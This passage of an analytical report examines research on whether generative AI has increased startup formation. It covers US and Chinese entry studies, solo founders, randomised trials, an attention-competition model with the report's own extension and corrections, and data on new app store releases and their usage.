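The result compares exposed industries with others, so it can overstate the number of additional companies. If ten founders each start a software company instead of a delivery business, exposed industries go from 100 new firms to 110 and the others from 100 to 90. The estimated increase would be 22%, although the total number of new firms is unchanged.

A larger problem with attributing new startups to cheaper building is that AI also created new things to sell. Bena and colleagues separated "AI-native" startups, whose products depend on generative AI, from "AI-enabled" ones, which use it in their own operations. Among the startups they could classify that began in 2023 or later, 42.8% were AI-native. A founder selling an AI sales assistant may be responding to demand for AI products and might have started the company even if code had remained expensive. Bena and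 colleagues conclude that new markets and lower costs both raised entry, but their 20% estimate doesn't separate the two effects.

The estimate also depends on what is counted. The difference was only 3.8% for applications for the tax number that US employers need, grouped into about 20 broad sectors. Broad sectors mix exposed and unexposed industries, and many applications never lead to a working business, so the two figures do not contradict each other. But "20% more startups" poorly describes American entrepreneurship as a whole.

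Gallacher used the same applications data over a longer period and found a less consistent pattern. Between October 2022 and March 2026, monthly applications rose by 46% in the highly exposed professional services sector and by 7% in construction, which has little exposure. But they also rose by just 7% in finance and insurance, the most exposed sector. The effect of exposure appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, then returned in the spring of 2024 and kept growing. A single estimate for the whole period is therefore not statistically significant. Gallacher suggests that agents may explain the later rise. That would fit the spread of coding tools, but anything else that favoured office work after 2024 would produce the same pattern.

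Remote work is one such possibility. Across the 19 sectors, exposure to AI correlates at 0.91 with the share of jobs that people can do from home. When Gallacher entered both into a regression for 82 narrower industries, remote work accounted for the whole increase and the effect of AI was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gallacher replies that working on a computer makes a job suitable for both AI and remote work, so controlling for remote work removes part of what the study is trying to measure. That is reasonable, but it also means that industry data alone cannot separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

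### The small firms of China

Cai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing neighbourhoods in the same city and quarter, which share the same local policies and economy. They estimate 5.038 additional firms per exposed neighbourhood each quarter. Over 10,183 neighbourhoods and eight quarters, that makes about 410,000 firms, or 6.0% of the 6.87 million that registered in China after ChatGPT's release. The estimate is sensitive to a few very busy neighbourhoods. When they limited extreme values, it fell to 3.7 or 2.5 firms, depending on the method, which lowers the share to 4.4% or 3.0%.

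Small firms account for all the growth. Exposed neighbourhoods gained 7.7 small firms a quarter and lost 3.1 large ones, where "small" means registered capital below one million yuan. Registered capital is the amount owners commit to invest over several years, not what they spend. In a discussion also titled *AI as "Co-founder"*, the MIT economist Hui Chen (2026) estimates very roughly that the total registered capital of new firms fell by 1.2 trillion yuan a year, and asks whether marginal companies are replacing ambitious ones.

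The study may also overstate AI's effect because it measures changes in the number of firms, not percentage changes. Small registrations rose and large ones fell across the whole country. If small registrations doubled everywhere, a neighbourhood with ten would gain ten and a neighbourhood with one would gain one, so the busier neighbourhood would seem to have responded more to AI. When the authors repeated the analysis for neighbourhoods that had many startups before 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI patents, the effect was about 85% smaller, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

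Few of these firms resemble software startups. Retail accounted for 1.6 of the five additional firms, the largest increase, followed by business services. The Chinese figures are better evidence that AI helps people open small businesses in general than that it brings more software companies to market.

### Smaller teams and lone founders

In the United States, Bena and colleagues found that startups in exposed industries began with nearly 25% fewer employees, or about one person fewer, since the average startup in their sample had 4.6. Startups with a single employee became much more common in exposed industries but not in others. The change in China was slight, with 1.4% fewer shareholders and 0.8% fewer executives per firm, but the typical firm there already had only one or two of each.

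Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new digital products and visitors vote on them. By 2025, launches by lone makers had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. The share of lone makers rose most in categories where teams had been the norm, such as business software and financial technology. Much of the growth in solo launches came from products that received no update in the year after launch, so many of the new founders were probably experimenting rather than starting a company.

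Teams nevertheless took a growing share of the top places in the site's daily rankings. Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from creating a product to developing and refining it, which supports the view that skill still decides which products succeed. But teams may also rank higher because they have more reach. The rankings depend on how many people vote and how quickly, and four makers can ask more friends and followers for votes than one can.

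The other explanation is that the top ten is now a smaller share of all launches. In 2022 the site had about 80 launches a day, so a product had to beat 88% of them to reach the top ten. With twice as many launches, it has to beat 94%. If teams were always more common at higher ranks, their share of the top ten could rise without any change in how good they are.

### Whether founders need less skill

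Bena and colleagues matched founders to LinkedIn profiles for about a third of the startups and found that, in exposed industries, founders increasingly came from jobs with tasks that people hand to AI, such as programming. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coding agents and chatbots replaced technical skill, because founders without that skill should then enter in greater numbers. Founders in exposed industries were also less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education, but their previous pay was no lower. They came more often from fast-growing employers and no more often from shrinking ones, so layoffs don't seem to have driven them to start companies.

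Mentions of AI skills in their profiles roughly doubled, which may partly reflect fashion, while mentions of raising capital, product development, and management and sales became less common relative to other industries. This counts somewhat against the view that distribution or judgement is now the scarce input, because people with experience in sales or product work might then be expected to start more of the companies. But the data show only who enters, not who succeeds. Engineers may be the first to notice that building has become easier, and may learn only later what selling requires.

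Cai and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found more first-time founders. In exposed neighbourhoods, the share of small firms whose founder had started another company in the previous three years fell by 2.5 percentage points. They infer that AI substitutes for experience by drafting documents and giving advice. Yet the increase in firms occurred where people had patented AI, while neighbourhoods with unusually many patents of other kinds gained only 0.16 firms a quarter. Chen asks why a tool that supposedly makes founders equal should need local experts. Chen also notes that the comparison was uneven, because only 6% of neighbourhoods counted as strong in AI while a quarter counted as strong in other patents.

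The dissertation *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* tests whether AI raised entry by filling gaps in founders' skills or by moving capital towards certain industries, and finds no evidence for either. Entry rose where AI could help and where experimentation matters, which suggests that cheaper experiments were the cause.

Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest an advantage for founders with technical knowledge. Startups cut more staff when AI could do more of their tasks, and they mostly cut junior people and those who carried out others' plans. The 8% reduction applies to a startup whose tasks are all exposed to AI. The average startup had 31% exposure, which would imply a cut of about 2.5%. The cuts were largest where the founder had worked as a programmer or studied computer science, while having founded a company before made no clear difference. Founders who can read code are probably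 more willing to give a junior developer's work to AI because they can tell when the AI is wrong.

These findings are compatible if AI replaces experience of running a company more easily than it replaces technical knowledge. A chatbot can explain how to register a firm or write a contractor's contract, which a first-time founder needs to learn only once, while technical knowledge remains useful every time the founder has to judge what the AI produced. This explanation may fit 2026 less well, because today's agents do far more without supervision than the tools founders had in 2023 and 2024. Startups can also buy technical ability now. About 95% of the AI-native startups that Bena and colleagues classified depended to a high or medium degree on models from outside suppliers, which their rivals can rent too.

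### Cheaper experiments and smaller bets

The experimentation argument is easy to state with numbers. An idea succeeds with probability p, pays V if it does, and costs C to try. A founder who cares only about expected profit tries it if

p × V > C

Suppose a successful company is worth $1 million (V) and trying an idea costs $100,000 (C). Then only ideas with more than a 10% chance of success are worth trying. Suppose also that $60,000 of the cost is building the product and $40,000 is finding enough people to test it on. If building became free, the founder would still have to spend $40,000 finding those people, so the minimum chance would fall to 4%. The additional companies would each have between a 4% and 10% chance, so the number of successes would rise while the success rate fell.

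Investors have responded as this predicts, making more but smaller investments. Gupta and colleagues compared venture capital firms that had previously invested more in exposed markets with those that had invested less. After ChatGPT, the first group made 7% more investments, and their average initial funding was 12% smaller. Together these changes imply that total spending fell by about 6%, although the estimated fall is not statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud computing service as a precedent, since earlier research linked it to more startup investments but weaker long-run performance.

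This time the companies seem to have done better. Exposed startups made 64% more code contributions on GitHub, were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, and were 21% more likely to receive venture funding. The studies of finished software show that code contributions overstate what a company gets done, so the sales figure is more interesting, as it suggests that some startups turned cheaper work into revenue. However, all of these companies began before ChatGPT appeared, and many already had customers by then.

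The evidence on newer companies conflicts. The many Product Hunt launches that nobody updated look like the long shots that the formula predicts. But *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* finds that firms formed after ChatGPT in industries suited to AI were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. The paper's explanation is that cheaper experiments help able founders most. The two studies also cover different populations, since a weekend project can appear on Product Hunt without becoming a firm.

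### What randomised trials found

Better founders may choose to use AI more often, so a comparison of users with non-users could mistake the founders' ability for an effect of AI. Randomised trials avoid this by assigning access to AI by lot. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. Half received a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and the others received a standard business guide.

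On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. Businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse because of it, and those above the median did about 15% better. The gain is uncertain (p = 0.07), but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to act on different parts of it. This replaced the authors' first explanation, that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published finding is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that judgement matters when help is cheap. However, it comes from a subgroup analysis, and the owners made at most a few hundred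 dollars in monthly profit and wanted advice, not software.

A newer trial is closer to software startups. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 high-growth startups. Every company received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly selected group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because every company had access to AI, the trial tests the value of knowing where to use it.

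The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labour did not change. One of them went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the ten-week programme.

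The revenue gains were largest at or above the 90th percentile, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained. For example, if nine companies have revenue of $1,000 each and a tenth has $10,000, average revenue rises to 1.9 times what it was when the tenth grows to $27,100 and the other nine don't grow.

Both trials contradict the idea that AI evens out founders' results, and both fit the view that judgement is scarce. But in the startup trial, a few case studies were enough to improve results. Anyone can copy a case study, so rivals will soon be able to buy that knowledge readily, and it will no longer be scarce. The top tenth must have had some advantage that the workshop did not supply. The trial does not identify this advantage, which could be judgement, technical skill or a list of customers. The Kenyan trial has a similar limit because it ranked owners by their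 past revenue and profit. An owner with high revenue may choose advice well or may just have a shop on a busier street.

Cheap experiments could make it less valuable to judge in advance which ideas are good. A founder who can afford to try ten ideas can rely more on people's reactions, as long as enough suitable people see each idea for those reactions to be informative. The founder then needs access to those people and the judgement to interpret their reactions.

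## What happens when more products compete for the same attention

When software is cheaper to build, founders can try more ideas, but people have no more time to look at them. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) formalizes this argument. Its model gives good reason to expect that the average new product will get less attention. It does not show that distribution has become the scarce input, because it leaves out the cost of reaching people. Adding that cost produces a shift towards distribution only if AI cuts the cost of building by a larger proportion than the cost of reaching people.

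### When attention runs short

The idea goes back to a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon remarked that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that recipients bear most of the cost of information. Software is similar, because the time a user spends learning it can cost more than its price. Suppose an app costs $5 and takes half an hour to learn, and the user's time is worth $40 an hour. Trying it costs the user $25. If building became free and the price fell to zero, trying it would still cost $20 in time.

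However, attention can be limited without being scarce. Falkinger (2005), in *Limited Attention as the Scarce Resource in an Information-Rich Economy*, modelled firms that must first get noticed and then compete for customers' money. Below a certain total of messages, buyers notice every message, and only the product and its price matter. Above that threshold, a message has to stand out from the rest. Falkinger based the strength it needs on Weber's law in psychology, which holds that people notice a change only if it exceeds a fixed percentage of what is already there. If the messages reaching a buyer add up to three times the threshold, each has to be three times as strong as at the threshold to be noticed.

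Falkinger calls economies below the threshold information-poor and those above it information-rich. Better information technology, rising incomes, international trade and powerful media can push an economy over the threshold. He finds that people are better off in the information-rich economy, but firms there waste money because when one strengthens its message, the others must strengthen theirs to be noticed.

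A software market can be in either state. A person choosing a to-do list app has hundreds to look through. The owner of a dental laboratory may know of three programs for managing orders and would gladly look at a fourth.

### Catovic's model

Catovic assumes that attention is scarce and asks what cheaper building does to the people who build. A market has a fixed total of attention, A, which is the number of consumers multiplied by what each can give. B builders each offer one product of the same quality. People can also ignore all of them and carry on with what they already use, and this outside option attracts as much attention as z new products would. Each builder therefore receives

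s = A/(B + z)

A builder earns p for each unit of attention and pays a fixed cost k to create the product, while serving additional users costs nothing. Profit is then

p·A/(B + z) − k

Free entry brings this to zero, and solving for B gives the number who enter:

B* = pA/k − z

Putting B* back into the first formula gives the attention each of them receives:

s* = k/p

Suppose A is 10,000, p is 1 and z is 100. If k is 4, then 2,400 builders enter and each gets 4 units of attention. If AI cuts k to 0.4, then 24,900 enter and each gets 0.4 units.

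Total attention, A, does not appear in the last formula. Suppose it doubles to 20,000 while k is still 4. At first the 2,400 builders get 8 units each and make a profit of 4. That profit attracts others, and entry stops only when there are 4,900 builders with 4 units each. The market then supports more builders, none of them richer than before. Catovic uses this result to answer the objection that AI assistants could relieve the shortage by examining products on people's behalf. Even if they did, new entrants would absorb the extra attention.

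Builders would do much better if fewer entered. With k at 4, their combined profit is highest when only 400 enter, each with 20 units of attention and a profit of 16. Each additional builder takes most of its attention from the others and ignores their loss. But users may prefer the crowded market, and the paper proves that for some values free entry brings in fewer products than is best for consumers.

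### What zero profit leaves open

Catovic concludes that cheaper building will intensify competition without making builders richer on average. Builders get no richer in the model because it assumes free entry, which keeps average profit at zero whatever building costs. That result would hold with or without AI, so it can't be evidence of a change in what is scarce.

Attention per product falls to a tenth of its earlier level because each product needs only a tenth as much to cover its costs, so the fall is also less alarming than it sounds. Catovic argues that the number of products can grow without limit while the number of viable companies cannot keep pace. In the basic model, though, every entrant breaks even, so the number of viable companies rises from 2,400 to 24,900. Catovic's claim holds only if products differ in quality or popularity, which the basic model rules out.

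In the model, one more unit of attention earns a founder p whether building is expensive or cheap. Its value relative to building rises, because the earnings from one unit used to pay for a quarter of a product and now pay for two and a half. That is some sign of a shift, but the model leaves out distribution, because every builder automatically receives an equal share of attention on entering, without advertising, selling or knowing anyone.

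### Adding the cost of reach

The extension in this part is this report's own and does not appear in Catovic's paper. Suppose each builder must also spend m to get in front of people before it can receive its share of attention. Free entry then continues until revenue covers both costs:

B* = pA/(k + m) − z

Each product now needs (k + m)/p units of attention to break even. The table keeps the earlier values and sets m at 2.

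| Creation cost (k) | Entrants with no reach cost | Entrants with a reach cost of 2 | Reach as a share of entry cost | Attention per product, with reach cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,400 | 1,567 | 33% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 24,900 | 4,067 | 83% | 2.4 |
| Close to 0 | No upper limit | Just under 4,900 | Almost 100% | Just over 2 |

With a reach cost, cutting the building cost k by nine tenths multiplies the number of entrants by only 2.6, compared with about ten without one. Entry can never pass 4,900, however cheap building becomes, because distribution now limits how many companies the market can hold.

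The rise from 33% to 83% supports only the claim about cost, and profit is more informative. A founder who pays less than m for reach keeps the difference as rent, because the market's revenue has to cover what everybody else pays. Halving the reach cost from 2 to 1 is therefore worth 1 to a single founder, both before and after AI. Halving the build cost is worth 2 to a single founder before AI, when k is 4, but only 0.2 afterwards, when k is 0.4. The more valuable advantage therefore shifts from building to reach. Halving the build cost was worth twice as much as halving the reach cost before AI, and it is worth a fifth as much afterwards.

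Founders who all pay the same for reach earn no rent from it, like the earlier startups bidding for the same advertising space. When their reach costs differ, cheaper building can raise the rent from an audience. Suppose the founders with the lowest reach costs enter first, and the nth pays n/1,000. If the building cost k is 4, about 1,665 founders enter and the last pays 1.67 for reach. If k falls to 0.4, about 2,916 enter and the last pays 2.92. The last entrant breaks even, so a founder with a reach cost of 0.5 earns a profit of 1.17 when k is 4 and 2.42 when k is 0.4. That founder's revenue falls by about two fifths, but the profit roughly doubles because the added competitors have to pay more to be noticed. More total attention also raises this founder's profit. Catovic's result that entrants absorb all the extra attention depends on founders being identical.

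All of this assumes that AI doesn't change the cost of reach. If AI cut m by nine tenths as well, about 16,567 builders would enter, reach would again be 33% of their costs, and an advantage in building would again be worth twice an equal advantage in reach. If crowding made reach more expensive, as Falkinger's threshold suggests it could, the shift would be larger than in the table.

Cheaper outreach might not even help the startups that use it. Anderson and de Palma (2025) model senders who "shout" to be noticed among other advertising and find that a higher cost of sending messages can make all of them better off. If AI makes sales emails almost free, each startup has a reason to send more, and replies per email may fall until no startup is better off.

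### How popularity feeds on itself

Real products don't receive equal attention. Catovic draws on two older explanations. One is the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars. When one seller can serve everybody at little extra cost, buyers don't need to settle for second best, so a small difference in quality becomes a large difference in income. The other is reinforcement, in which products that already have users attract more, for example through recommendations, rankings or compatibility with what colleagues use.

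To combine the two, Catovic lets a fixed fraction of all attention move in each period. The chance that a moving unit goes to a product with x units of attention and quality q is proportional to

x^α · e^(βq)

Here β measures how strongly people respond to quality, and α measures the strength of reinforcement. If α is 0, popularity makes no difference. If α is ½, a product with four times as many users as an equally good rival attracts twice as many new users, and if α is 1, it attracts four times as many.

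For any α below 1, the market settles where each product gains as much attention as it loses. This requires x to be proportional to x^α · e^(βq), and solving for x gives

x proportional to e^(βq/(1−α))

Reinforcement thus magnifies differences in quality. If one product would win twice the attention of another on quality alone, it wins four times as much when α is 0.5 and 32 times as much when α is 0.8.

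Stronger reinforcement produces a different kind of outcome. A well-known network model by Barabási and Albert, which Catovic cites, corresponds to α = 1 with no differences in quality. It produces a power law in which about a hundredth as many products reach an audience at least ten times as large. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, by Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, solves a related model and finds that very large winners are much rarer when reinforcement is below 1. When it is above 1, one member of the network ends up with nearly all the links.

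The formula for x includes each product's quality but not its initial audience. So when α, the strength of reinforcement, is below 1, any head start eventually fades, and two equally good products end up level even if one began with a hundred times as many users. Catovic does not discuss this implication, and advises founders that early traction has disproportionate value because it compounds. That would follow if α were at least 1, but the paper's estimate for the App Store is about 0.6. At that level, popularity amplifies the reward for quality rather than replacing it, which fits better with the view that skill determines success than with the view that distribution does. A head start may still help a startup survive until its rivals catch up or run out of money.

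In the simulations, every product begins with the same positive amount of attention. A product that began with none would never gain any if α is above 0, because its x^α would be zero. The model therefore assumes that each builder already has some users, so it also leaves out the difficulty new founders have in getting their first ones.

### An experiment with songs

We can't tell from a single market whether its winners deserved to win, because we can't rerun it to see if they would win again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this by running several copies of the same market at once. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs when choosing what to hear and download. The researchers randomly divided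 the rest into eight "worlds," where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that chose independently. They were also less predictable, since the same song could succeed in one world and not in another. Both effects grew in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly.

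Early luck therefore lasted longer than Catovic's formula allows. The formula describes average behaviour in a large market, where chance cancels out, but chance still matters when a song has only three downloads. Somebody with an audience could give a product its first downloads rather than leave them to luck, and the experiment suggests that this would help most with products of middling quality. However, each person in the experiment took part once and lost nothing by downloading a mediocre song, whereas people can delete a mediocre app after trying it, and a company that pays for one every month will eventually notice that it is mediocre.

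### Checking the simulations

Catovic illustrates the model with simulations, and the last of them appears to reproduce the App Store. The figures do not agree with the paper's own formulas. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and β is 1, the formula for x implies that attention follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of attention follows a bell curve. Its spread is σ/(1 − α). For such a distribution, the share of attention held by the top 1% of products is

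Φ(σ/(1 − α) − 2.326)

With no reinforcement and a spread of 1, the top 1% should hold 9.2%, but Catovic reports 4.8%. The 9.2% is Φ(1 − 2.326), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value and 2.326 is the value with 1% of the curve above it.

| Simulation | Spread of quality (σ) | Reinforcement (α) | Top 1% share in the paper | Top 1% share by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
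| 1,000 builders | 1 | 0 | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 builders | 1 | 0.5 | 18.3% | 37.2% |
| App Store | 1.5 | 0 | 9.2% | 20.4% |
| App Store | 1.5 | 0.3 | 31.4% | 42.7% |
| App Store | 1.5 | 0.6 | 68.7% | 92.3% |
| App Store | 1.5 | 0.8 | 89.3% | Almost 100% |

With only 1,000 builders, chance could move the top share by a percentage point or two, but it could not explain the gaps in the other measures. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality, should be 0.52 in the first row, but the paper reports 0.31. The typical product should get 61% of the average attention, not the reported 78%. The first simulation's 500 rounds are also more than enough for the market to settle, so when α is 1, the ten best products should end up with practically all the attention. The paper gives them 62.7%. The formula proves the general finding that stronger reinforcement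 concentrates attention, but the individual numbers are not reliable.

This affects Catovic's main empirical result, that reinforcement (α) of about 0.6 reproduces a market in which the top 1% of publishers get 70% of downloads. With α at 0.6 and σ at 1.5, the formula gives them 92%. A share of 70% requires σ/(1 − α) to be 2.85, which at the same σ means reinforcement of about 0.47.

The 70% is also from the first quarter of 2016 in the United States, although Catovic describes the data as being from 2025. It comes from *94% of U.S. App Store Revenue Comes From the Top 1%* (Nelson, 2016), which covers 127,000 publishers that had at least one app in the store's rankings, whereas the simulation has 800,000 publishers and worldwide downloads. *91% of App Revenue Comes from the Top 1% of Publishers* (Cruz, 2022) is a closer match. It covers 900,000 publishers worldwide on Apple's and Google's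 stores, where the top 1% had 79% of new downloads in the first half of 2022. Using that 79% would put reinforcement at about 0.52.

The data determine only the ratio σ/(1 − α), so neither estimate is a measurement of reinforcement. Catovic chose 1.5 for the spread of quality because 1 seemed too narrow. With the same 70%, a spread of 1 would imply reinforcement of 0.65, a spread of 2 would imply 0.30, and a spread of 2.85 would imply none. It therefore doesn't follow that differences in quality cannot account for the concentration on their own, as Catovic concludes. The App Store's download shares are consistent with a market where popular apps gain downloads because they are already popular, and also with one where a few publishers make far better apps than everybody else.

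The log-normal distribution fits rather well. With a spread of 2.85 and the paper's total of 38 billion downloads, it implies that about 23% of publishers have fewer than 100 downloads. Catovic cites close to a quarter of apps below that level. One figure is for publishers and the other is for apps, but nobody adjusted the formula to match Catovic's figure.

### More products and more inequality

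Catovic also says that adding builders makes results more unequal, but B does not appear in the paper's formulas for the top 1%'s share, the Gini coefficient, or the typical product's share of the average. If the new products are like the old ones, the top 1% keeps the same share of attention but includes more companies. A fixed number of leaders would hold a smaller share. With a spread of 2.85, the hundred largest of 10,000 products hold 70% of attention, and the hundred largest of 100,000 hold about 41%.

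Easier building could increase inequality by letting in people who put little effort into their products, which widens the spread of quality. These extra products can also make the statistics misleading. If 90,000 products that nobody ever opens are added to the same 10,000, the top 1% grows from 100 products to 1,000, and its share rises from 70% to 94% even though users' behavior hasn't changed. A rising share for the top 1% is therefore weak evidence that success has become harder for serious companies. Comparing similar products from earlier and later cohorts would be more informative.

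### How well the assumptions hold

Catovic treats total attention as fixed, citing evidence that the average smartphone user has used about 30 apps a month for years. This assumption seems reasonable for apps that people open for pleasure, but less clearly so for business software. A program that files tax returns may earn thousands of dollars a year and take an hour of anyone's time. Revenue per unit of attention, p, varies so much between a free game and a payroll system that it makes little sense to treat them as one market.

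AI may also add to the supply of attention. Simon argued that an information system reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An assistant that compares forty invoicing programs and recommends two would meet this condition, unlike one that sends its user a daily list of new apps. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the potential effect of AI among the directions for further research. If assistants come to choose software, startups will still need distribution, but they will have to get assistants to recommend their products as well as persuade buyers.

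In the model, every product is also an equally close rival of every other. Fifty copies of an invoicing app would take attention from games and maps as readily as from one another. In reality, they would mostly divide the attention of people who want to send invoices. If that attention totals 1,000 units and is split equally, five apps get 200 each and fifty get 20. Crowding is therefore worse than the model implies in heavily copied categories, and milder for a product that does something new. Some products also create demand for others, as a popular spreadsheet does for its add-ons, and Catovic suggests making such complements to escape the competition.

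Unrelated products do compete for attention. In *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (Anderson and de Palma, 2012), advertisers compete on price only within their own sector but for attention with advertisers in every sector, so when one sector becomes more profitable and advertises more, the others lose share. The owner of the dental laboratory may have only three programs to choose from and still miss the email about a fourth among messages from lenders and recruiters.

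The model also makes old habits too weak, because it treats everything as equally close. In the example without a reach cost, people give 4% of their attention to the products they already use when k is 4, and only 0.4% when k is 0.4, even though the new products are no better. People don't stop using email because 20,000 more apps exist. The model therefore probably overstates how much attention new products can win in total, and so how many of them the market can support.

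### Software that needs no audience

Catovic argues that crowding also occurs inside companies, where tools that employees make for their colleagues compete for attention even though they don't have to find a market. Users made over three million customised versions of ChatGPT within two months of OpenAI allowing this in late 2023, and companies with more than 500 data dashboards typically find that 30% to 40% of their reports are redundant. But these figures come largely from industry websites, and Catovic acknowledges that systematic measurement is limited.

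A tool that someone makes for their own use doesn't need attention or reach, because its maker already knows it exists. It is worth making if its value to that one user exceeds k. For example, a program that would save a shop owner $300 of work is worth making for $100 and an evening, but not for $4,000. Much of the new software that coding agents make possible may be of this kind, and a tool of this kind having only one user doesn't show that distribution has become scarcer.

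Cheaper building can still hurt startups. When customers can make a rough version themselves, the outside option z grows, and every increase of one in z removes one entrant from the market. The price a startup can charge, p, also falls, because few people will pay $50 a month for something they could build in a weekend. Competition between near-identical products lowers p too, although Catovic holds it constant. In the extended model, if p fell from 1 to 0.4 while k fell from 4 to 0.4, the number of entrants would be 1,567, the same as before building became cheap.

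## Whether the new apps and books find users

Online stores record when a product appears and roughly how many people take it up, so their records can be used to check whether lower building costs lead to products that people use. The number of new iPhone apps has risen sharply since early 2025, but the total use of new apps has not. Slightly more apps than before probably reach a modest audience, while many more reach almost no one. Amazon's ebook market had a similar surge in new books about two years earlier, and its data provide more evidence about the causes.

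### A surge with a precedent

Most counts of new apps come from two research firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures. According to The Information, Sensor Tower's yearly count fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers published 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. In *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, Sellers (2026) reports the latest estimate, about 560,000 for the first half of 2026, double the number in the same period of 2025. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 for the second, compared with roughly 152,000 a year earlier, so growth was still speeding up.

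Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* gives a lower figure for 2025, 557,000 new apps, up 24% from 448,000. Much of the difference is probably because Appfigures seems to have published its count in early December. At the same daily rate, a full year would come to about 600,000. The two firms nearly agree on the low point before the surge, 424,000 for Appfigures and about 420,000 for Sensor Tower, as TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports.

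Other differences are harder to explain. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* describes a chart of Sensor Tower data in which new apps grew by 24% in 2025, not 30%, and by 60% in December alone. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* gives Appfigures' growth figure for the first quarter of 2026 as 60%, not 84%, and advises caution about such reports. The firms may differ in how they define a new app and in how they treat apps that have since left the store. Omitting those apps lowers the counts for earlier years and makes growth look faster. The exact rate is uncertain, but all the counts show a large rise.

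The surge is less unusual over a longer period. Appfigures counted more than a million new apps in 2016, long before coding agents, and 2026 would only slightly exceed that total if the pace of its first half continued. By 2018 the annual number had fallen to 474,000. Appfigures attributes that fall to crowded categories and to apps becoming harder to discover, which supports the view that distribution was already a serious problem for app makers.

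Appfigures also doubts that AI alone caused the recovery. It credits subscriptions, which made small apps profitable, and TikTok and Instagram, where small teams found they could attract users with videos instead of paid advertising. If so, some of the new developers entered the market because reaching users had become easier.

### What total downloads leave out

App Store downloads rose just 2% in the first half of 2026, as Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*. If new apps kept the same share of downloads, the average new app got about half as many downloads as a year earlier.

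But that share may have changed. Suppose new apps used to account for 10 of every 100 downloads and now account for 20 of every 102. The average new app would get as many downloads as before, while older apps would fall from 90 downloads to 82. The total cannot establish the claim in TechSpot's headline that "no one is downloading" the new apps, because that requires separate figures for new apps.

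### Following each month's new apps

Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases, also measured how much new apps were used. They grouped the apps into monthly cohorts and added up each cohort's use in its first three months. Their data are weekly snapshots of Apple's App Store and Google Play from Similarweb, a firm that tracks online stores, and daily snapshots of the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

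| Store | New products per month | Total use in first three months | Share with a very small audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | Ratings roughly flat | Fewer than 10 ratings: 79%, rising to 86% |
| Google Play | About 42,000 in January 2025; about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Downloads roughly flat | Up to 100 downloads: a smaller rise |
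| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Downloads falling, as they were before 2025 | Fewer than 10 downloads: 18%, rising to 31% |

Only the App Store had a sudden increase in new software. Google Play had over 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020, so its recent growth reverses a small part of a long decline. Chrome extensions began to increase in number in 2024, before coding agents. On SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, the number of new projects did not accelerate.

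The shares in the last column are not comparable between stores. Apple does not publish download numbers, so the study counts ratings instead, and most people who use an app never rate it. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, an app with ten ratings has a thousand users. An iPhone app with fewer than ten ratings may therefore still have several hundred users, whereas a Chrome extension with fewer than ten downloads has almost none.

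### Why more apps may have an audience

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps did little for users. Total use stayed flat, whereas a few new blockbusters or many small successes would have raised it. They also consider the possibility that people used apps no more than before but found ones that suited them better. They rule this out in the main text because a larger share of new apps failed to find even a small audience, but in the introduction they write only that the evidence does not strongly support it.

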